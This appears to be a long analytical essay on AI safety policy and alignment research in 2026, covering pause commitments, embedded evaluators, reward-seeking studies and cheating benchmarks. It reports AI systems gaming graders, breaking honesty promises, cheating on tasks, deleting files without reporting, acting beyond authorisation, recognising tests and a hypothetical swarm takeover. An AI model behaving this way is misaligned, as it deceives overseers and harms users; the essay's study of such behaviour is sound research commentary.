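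Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had hoped that its thresholds would help build agreement about the risks, but found that a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. It also pointed out that, according to the research organisation RAND, the strictest security standard it had in mind was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company can't reasonably promise to meet such a standard on its own.

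Many people inside the industry agree that competition discourages restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

Still, pressure to keep going doesn't show that stopping would do harm unless Anthropic also assumes that its rivals wouldn't follow its example. Williams and Freund think a pause might have had some influence, because it would have credibly signaled danger and could have spurred others to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt Anthropic's good practices after losing recruits to it, and calls such effects "very strong".

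The two positions are compatible only if a pause differs from the practices that rivals have copied, and it probably does. A company gains recruits at a modest cost when it copies a popular safety practice, but it gives up customers when it copies a rival's pause. If it carries on instead, it may win the rival's customers.

Anthropic must also assume that whoever took its place would be a good deal less careful. The importance of this is easiest to see with numbers. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Roger Dearnaley imagines an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60% if another company does. The risk of disaster is then $R_0 = 20\%$ if Anthropic carries on and $R_2 = 40\%$ if it stops and the others don't. Suppose the risk would fall to $R_1 = 10\%$ if everyone slowed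 down, and that a pause has a probability $q$ of bringing that about. A pause lowers the overall risk when

$$q\,(R_0 - R_1) > (1-q)\,(R_2 - R_0).$$

With these figures, a pause is worthwhile only if $q is more than two-thirds, so stopping alone looks unwise. But if rivals were only slightly more dangerous, with $R_2$ at 22%, any $q$ above one-sixth would be enough. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The people best placed to estimate how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals probably work at Anthropic. Managers at every other frontier company could make the same argument about their own company, and if they all believe it, nobody will stop.

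Anthropic's argument also depends on the company doing more good than harm by staying in the race, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". It depends, too, on safety research needing the newest models. This has some merit, since some faults may appear only in more capable systems. However, a company that pauses for a few months keeps the models it already has, and researchers have learned a good deal about supervising stronger systems by experimenting on small ones. The argument is a much stronger case against dropping out for years than against pausing for a few months.

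### What GovAI's researchers made of the change

Williams and Freund, who were giving their own views and not GovAI's official position, at first disliked the new policy. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic won't cause the same alarm by publishing a report in which it admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.

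On reflection, they became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a commitment the company won't follow. They particularly value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explains in such a structured way why it went ahead.

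Their conclusion depends on their openly stated judgement that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. People who thought the promise had a real chance of working have lost more. The rewrite also only partly fixed one of the problems that prompted it. The old rules gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, declaring a model "highly capable" can still oblige Anthropic to delay or to admit reviewers.

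Williams and Freund's most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A rival's recklessness is hardly a reason to avoid a budget, though it is a reason not to stop for a year. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

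### A cancelled release and a postponed training run

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within the tasks it was authorised to do and one on how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

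OpenAI gave up something valuable when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had been releasing models very quickly, with one earlier that month and two more the week before. The cancellation is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, and much better evidence than a count of reviews.

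But OpenAI lost only weeks, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company with no interest in ethics might also have made the same choice, since few customers want software that uses their apps without permission and then misleads them about it. Holding back a model that customers would have liked, because it could harm other people, would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities.

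On 30 November 2026, Amodei, who had called for a slower pace in September, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

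At the same time, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Amodei presents these steps as voluntary, so the company showed more restraint in November than it had been willing to promise in February.

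The announcement came at a delicate time commercially. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had joined the stock market only 11 days before, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its share price still rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), citing Reuters. Perhaps shareholders thought a six-week delay would cost little, or perhaps they valued the reputation for caution. Either explanation makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice, though it remains just as useful.

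The delay will do very little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals carried on as before. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

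The figure of two or three days is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one company can slow the race. But Anthropic was trying to protect and align one model better, and the figure is a poor measure of that. A fairer test is whether the model it trains in January is harder to steal and better behaved than a November version would have been.

Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's model. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require delayed it by 126. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly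 worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

Outsiders can't easily confirm even the six weeks. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose that deception. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

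### Evaluators inside the companies

An independent evaluator working inside the company could settle questions like these. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR access much like that of employees. METR is an outside nonprofit that tests companies' models or checks their safety claims. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other external evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

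OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. Anthropic's rules for formal reviews of its Risk Reports contain a good remedy. The reviewer sees almost everything, then states publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any of them bear on its disagreements with the company. Delays could matter more than redactions, because when a company releases several models in a month, a report that arrives two months late may describe a model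 that few people still use.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Amodei evidently recognises this difference, because he wants a law that would require embedded evaluators, along with tests by government agencies or organisations that they license.

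Another objection is that the evaluators are too close to the companies they check. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped to write Anthropic's first RSP, the policy at the centre of this dispute, and Anthropic thanked it for its "key insights and expertise" when the policy was published. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, took investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to models and computing credits, and it couldn't do its work without their cooperation.

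Anthropic's policy rules out some conflicts of interest for reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Nor should a reviewer's income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. However, the rules don't exclude old friends, former colleagues or people who hope for a job at Anthropic. Excluding them all might leave hardly anyone qualified, because the field is small and many people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a frontier company or by working alongside one.

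## Can more money and computing power solve alignment?

More money and computing power would probably fix many of the faults that researchers can already detect in AI models. There is much less reason to think they would fix faults that nobody can reliably detect, which most worry people who fear losing control of AI. Models from different companies misbehave at very different rates, so a developer's choices clearly matter. But training can teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards, and a model like that can pass a safety test without having the goals its developer intended.

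### What companies and funders spend

Nobody knows how much the world spends on alignment. Frontier companies rarely publish their safety budgets, so outsiders estimate spending by counting people, grants or papers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, of whom about 600 did technical research. If each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, the total would be $550 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, roughly nine times as much.

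Grants are smaller still. In February 2025, the American foundation Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. That July, the British government launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of roughly $400 billion that year, mostly in data centres. The grants and investments are not directly comparable, because much of the hardware serves customers rather than research.

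Counts of papers also suggest that safety gets a small share of AI research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. These counts are only a rough guide to spending, because companies keep some of their research private and one paper may cost a thousand times as much as another. In 2024, prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called in *Science* for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

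Even with full access to the accounts, people would disagree about what to count. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to help with a crime and also makes it more pleasant to use. Companies spend heavily on safety if this counts as safety research, but otherwise most of them probably devote only a few per cent of their spending to it. The total can also change quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, equal to about a sixth of the technical safety researchers McAleese had counted worldwide the year before.

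Companies clearly spend many times more on making AI capable than on aligning it, though the exact ratio is uncertain. They could afford much more alignment research, but whether it would succeed depends on what kind of problem alignment is.

### Apollo or P versus NP?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between, in order of difficulty. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve.

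Money helps most if alignment resembles the Apollo program, where engineers knew roughly what they had to build and could see whether a rocket had worked. The United States spent about $25 billion on the Moon landings, in the dollars of the time, and employed around 400,000 people at the peak. If alignment is more like P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, doubling the number of researchers may achieve little, because a solution needs a new idea and nobody knows who will have it.

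Alignment researchers often can't tell whether their methods have worked. Suppose a company trains a model to be honest, and the model then gives honest answers in every test. It may have become honest, or it may have learned to give honest answers when someone is likely to check. The company can spend ten times as much on the same training and still not know which.

A method can also work on today's models and fail on stronger ones. Human ratings, for example, stop being useful once a model's work is too complicated for people to follow. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments addressed this problem, but only with small models in place of people.

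### Training a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

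The researchers used snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

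Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Each percentage below comes from about 300 attempts.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

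The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it almost always honest. That could reassure a company, since a model that follows the grader will behave well if the grader is good. But the model's honesty would then depend on its believing that someone is grading it and wants the truth.

The same pattern appeared with morally unimportant habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 became more inclined to side with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and an invented European law. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks,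 it identified the right party each time.

OpenAI's customers did not use these o3 snapshots, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. It may also not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. Olmo probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference, but the result is still a good reason not to treat reward-seeking as inevitable.

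Where reward-seeking does arise, spending more on the usual corrective training may not help. A developer who catches a model lying would normally train it not to lie. An aligned model might learn to be honest from this training, while a reward-seeking one might learn only that graders dislike lies in that kind of test. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

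### How a bad habit spreads

Some researchers now try to predict which behaviours will become more common during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. The model makes a group of attempts at a task, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and $g$ the amount by which those attempts outscore the others. If $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, a measure of how common it is, then

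$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that reflects how fast the model learns.

By this equation, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts grow about 25 times more slowly than those of a behaviour that appears in half. A fault that earns a high score can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, so a tester who looks early may dismiss it. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became far more or less common during training.

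They also found that the equation accurately predicted the decline in misbehaviour when they changed what the reward function favoured. This is an argument for spending more, because a developer who can predict a fault can change the reward before the fault spreads.

Reward-seeking is a harder case. If a reward-seeking attempt and an honest attempt earn the same score, $g$ is zero and training doesn't favour the honest one. If the grader makes mistakes that only a reward-seeking model exploits, $g$ is positive and reward-seeking spreads. More compute doesn't change this. The same mathematics implies that the average score rises in proportion to how much scores vary within each group. Training therefore stops having any effect once every attempt scores the same, even if the grader measures the wrong thing.

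Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more general way to measure what makes traits spread. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The reasoning is that a habit like running a program's tests twice helps only in coding, while working out what the grader will reward helps in every environment. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

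This is a problem for developers because adding variety is the usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. If an agent has learned to run to the right because the prize was always there, the developer can move the prize. Developers have no equally simple way to separate "do what is wanted" from "do what scores well" when the grader decides what counts as wanted. If the prediction holds for frontier models, companies could make reward-seeking worse by buying more of the training they already use.

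Good traits may spread widely too. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects. The conversations tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. The model then did better on most of more than 50 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour. Defenders of more spending would hope to see such broad benefits from so little training. But a reward-seeking model might also do better on such tests, so repeating the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on the improved model would be useful.

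### What the differences in cheating show

The best current evidence that developers can reduce misbehaviour comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, each repeated several times, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

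Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. If developers had no idea how to reduce cheating, we would not expect one leading model to cheat nearly eighty times as often as another. This is strong evidence against the most extreme doubt about whether companies can make AI safe, that nothing they do makes any difference.

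The Gray Swan results are weaker evidence that money makes the difference. Google is much richer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its models did worse. Its models also differed greatly from one another. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of it, cheated in 18.6%. Gray Swan didn't measure what each developer spent on preventing cheating. The gaps could come from different priorities, from better methods, or from some models being built to be cheap and fast.

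According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its own tests that how often a model cheats depends a good deal on how its developers trained it, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable it is. In those tests, a model must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system while staying within set limits. Cheating means taking a shortcut that the rules ban or that falls outside the task.

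Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, across 475 runs each. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be chance, so they show no clear progress between versions. Gray Swan found a much lower rate, 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it used different tasks and a different definition of cheating. Confirming an improvement would take a new round of AISI's tests.

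Both organisations could recognise cheating because they had set the rules. A developer can train against faults like these, then test again to see whether the rate has fallen. During 2026, agents from leading companies also took unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Good results on ordinary tasks therefore don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

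### Is a better score a safer model?

Ren and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that a high score on a safety test may reflect little more than capability. To detect this, they collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety test's results correlated with that score.

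Scores on many safety tests correlated closely with model capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for two well-known tests, one of moral judgement and one of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Other tests, including several of whether a model resists attempts to trick it into bypassing its safeguards, showed little correlation with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

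An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But capability work will improve those scores anyway, so money set aside for safety does more good in areas where capability work doesn't raise scores. Cheating seems to be one of those areas. AISI says that capability alone doesn't explain it, and some recent models in Gray Swan's test cheat far more than others released in the same month.

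More capable models have since created a different measurement problem, because they can often tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected alignment test results. Højmark and colleagues found examples even in tests for reward-seeking. One model reasoned that graders would reward siding with users, so it gave the aligned answer for the reason the test was meant to expose. This is partly why the researchers used training to change the models' beliefs about what the grader liked, instead of telling them in the prompt.

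Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check either. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026), one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, offers a more troubling explanation. He argues that the part of a model that talks to users and apologises for mistakes doesn't control the part that writes code. He compares it to an ambassador who sincerely promises peace while his government prepares to invade. His view rests mainly on his own use of the models, but AISI's results support the practical point that a model's account of itself is poor evidence of what it will do.

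Companies increasingly use AI to do the testing, which lets them turn computing power directly into safety work. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. Their first attempts failed because the auditor learned to earn high scores by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

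Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including some models with no hidden behaviours. The small auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, against 68.0 for a much larger model, and it rarely raised false alarms. The researchers fixed the problem cheaply, but they could do so only because they had planted the behaviours themselves and knew the right answers. They also cite a study in which the auditing systems companies use today largely failed against models that other researchers had trained to resist them.

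### Google DeepMind's bet on sparse autoencoders

Researchers would depend less on a model's behaviour if they could read its concepts and goals directly. Many hoped that a tool called a sparse autoencoder would make this possible, and companies invested heavily in it.

The difficulty is that a language model doesn't store one concept in each of its artificial neurons. A single neuron may respond to legal language, Korean text and dates, and a concept such as deception may be spread over thousands of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activity of those neurons as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list:

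$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activity at one point in the model, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing $x$ accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so most values of $f_i$ are zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name.

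Early results were exciting. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. Two months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Making it took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

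In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the detector's training data. They compared the results with those of a linear probe, a very simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity.

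The linear probe was close to perfect and needed almost no compute. The detectors built from sparse autoencoders did worse, despite taking a large amount of compute. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team moved most of its effort to other research and suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that this was the wrong job for the tool. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what researchers already know to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In an experiment Anthropic published the same month as Google DeepMind's results, four teams tried to discover a secret objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders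 were among the tools that helped, though searching the training data also worked.

Google DeepMind never called sparse autoencoders useless, and in December 2025 it released a larger collection of them for its Gemma 3 models. The defenders are probably right that the tool is more useful for exploring than for detecting. But exploring is a much smaller achievement than reading a model's goals, and it's harder to test than detecting. Google DeepMind could tell that its results were disappointing because it knew which requests were harmful. If researchers use the tool to look for unknown dangers and find none, they can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the tool missed something.

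### Is the hard part still to come?

Some researchers think alignment is already going well enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress, down from his earlier estimate of 40–50%.

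They have two main reasons. The first is that language models start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already have a good grasp of what people mean by "helpful" or "harmful". Older AI systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody knew how to give them human values. The second reason is that progress has been gradual. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. A well-aligned model can then help supervise the next, slightly stronger one.

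Garriga-Alonso was replying to Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. So far, people have been able to check whether a model is misbehaving. The crucial problem, which nobody has yet had to face, is overseeing systems smarter than the people checking them. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode".

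Hubinger also doubts that developers will always get a second chance. A misaligned model could cause a disaster without seizing power. Companies will use their models to help build the next ones, and a misaligned model could sabotage safety research or pass on its own goals to its successor. If the sabotage went unnoticed, nobody would learn from it.

Much of this disagreement is about how much more capable each new model will be than the last. Hubinger thinks capability is rising exponentially, so he expects the gaps to grow and it to become harder for each model to supervise the next. His critics answer that this depends on how capability is measured. On scales built from standard tests, models have improved by roughly constant amounts. But these scores can't settle the matter, because testing whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes needs its own experiments. Garriga-Alonso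 is optimistic, but he credits Anthropic's work with much of the progress and thinks the present level of investment is about right.

Others think the problem is solvable but that companies won't solve it by themselves. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, believes safe AI is possible. But he says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks we accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, calls the existential risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try" and has written that it could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

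Greenblatt, who addresses the question most directly, thinks more resources would help a great deal. But he is describing a world where people try very hard and governments coordinate, not one where companies spend more on safety while racing as before. He also expects many current methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. His 7% is an informed judgement, like the survey estimates of risk, and no experiment supports that particular number.

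Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, is more alarmed about the near future. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence of this gaming. They can't confirm his timing, and breaking a promise to finish a coding task is much less serious than a takeover. But if he is right about the three years, even a very large increase in funding would have little time to work, because it takes time to train new researchers and test new methods.

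### Paying for the alignment that sells

Extra money might also go to the wrong kind of alignment. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai, a doctoral student in computer science, argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Companies train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest, which are sensible qualities in a product. Dai points out that marketing departments were collecting human feedback through focus groups long before AI companies did. The result may be a chatbot that sounds good without being good. She doesn't accuse the researchers of bad faith, because an organisation's aims can differ from those of the people in it.

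Dai's criticism doesn't fit all of the companies' research. For example, deliberately training misaligned models to test whether an auditor would catch them doesn't help a company sell chatbots. When safety work is also profitable, that is often useful, because a company will pay for it without outside pressure. Customers don't want an agent that deletes another team's files, which probably helps to explain why some developers have reduced cheating so much.

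Commercial pressure affects which problems get solved first. A company that reduces cheating by its models can sell a more reliable agent this year, whereas learning to supervise superhuman models solves a problem its customers don't yet have. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was working on that problem, struggled to get the computing power it had been promised. A bigger safety budget would help this research most if the company, a funder or a law reserved part of the money for it. Otherwise managers will be tempted to spend the money on faults that customers can see.

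## Are the companies' safety warnings a business strategy?

The leaders of frontier companies almost certainly believe their warnings about AI, since several of them were giving the same warnings before they had any AI to sell. But some of the rules they want would probably also help their companies. When they called for a slowdown in September 2026, some critics who accepted that their fear was sincere still did not trust the plan.

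### Three days in September

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

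He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

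The essay appeared days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in protest. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the leaders who joined Amodei. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a joint body to test advanced models, which Hassabis had proposed in July.

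On Sunday, David Sacks told the companies they could slow down if they wanted to, but should stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March. On Monday, share prices dipped around the world and Trump dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took the call on stage. Trump told him that the push for a slowdown was politically motivated, Bloomberg reported.

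Any hope of quick action was gone by Tuesday. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Bradley Olson (2026) blames a lack of trust. He writes that most people agreed the industry needed oversight, but few trusted the companies or the safety advocates who came from inside them.

### Hype, distraction and capture

Critics who call the warnings a strategy have different strategies in mind, and each would leave different evidence.

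Some think the companies' safety warnings are advertising, because a model clever enough to wipe out humanity must also be clever enough to do routine office work. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". If the warnings are hype, we would expect companies to emphasize the danger when doing so helps sales and to say less when it would lose them money or political support.

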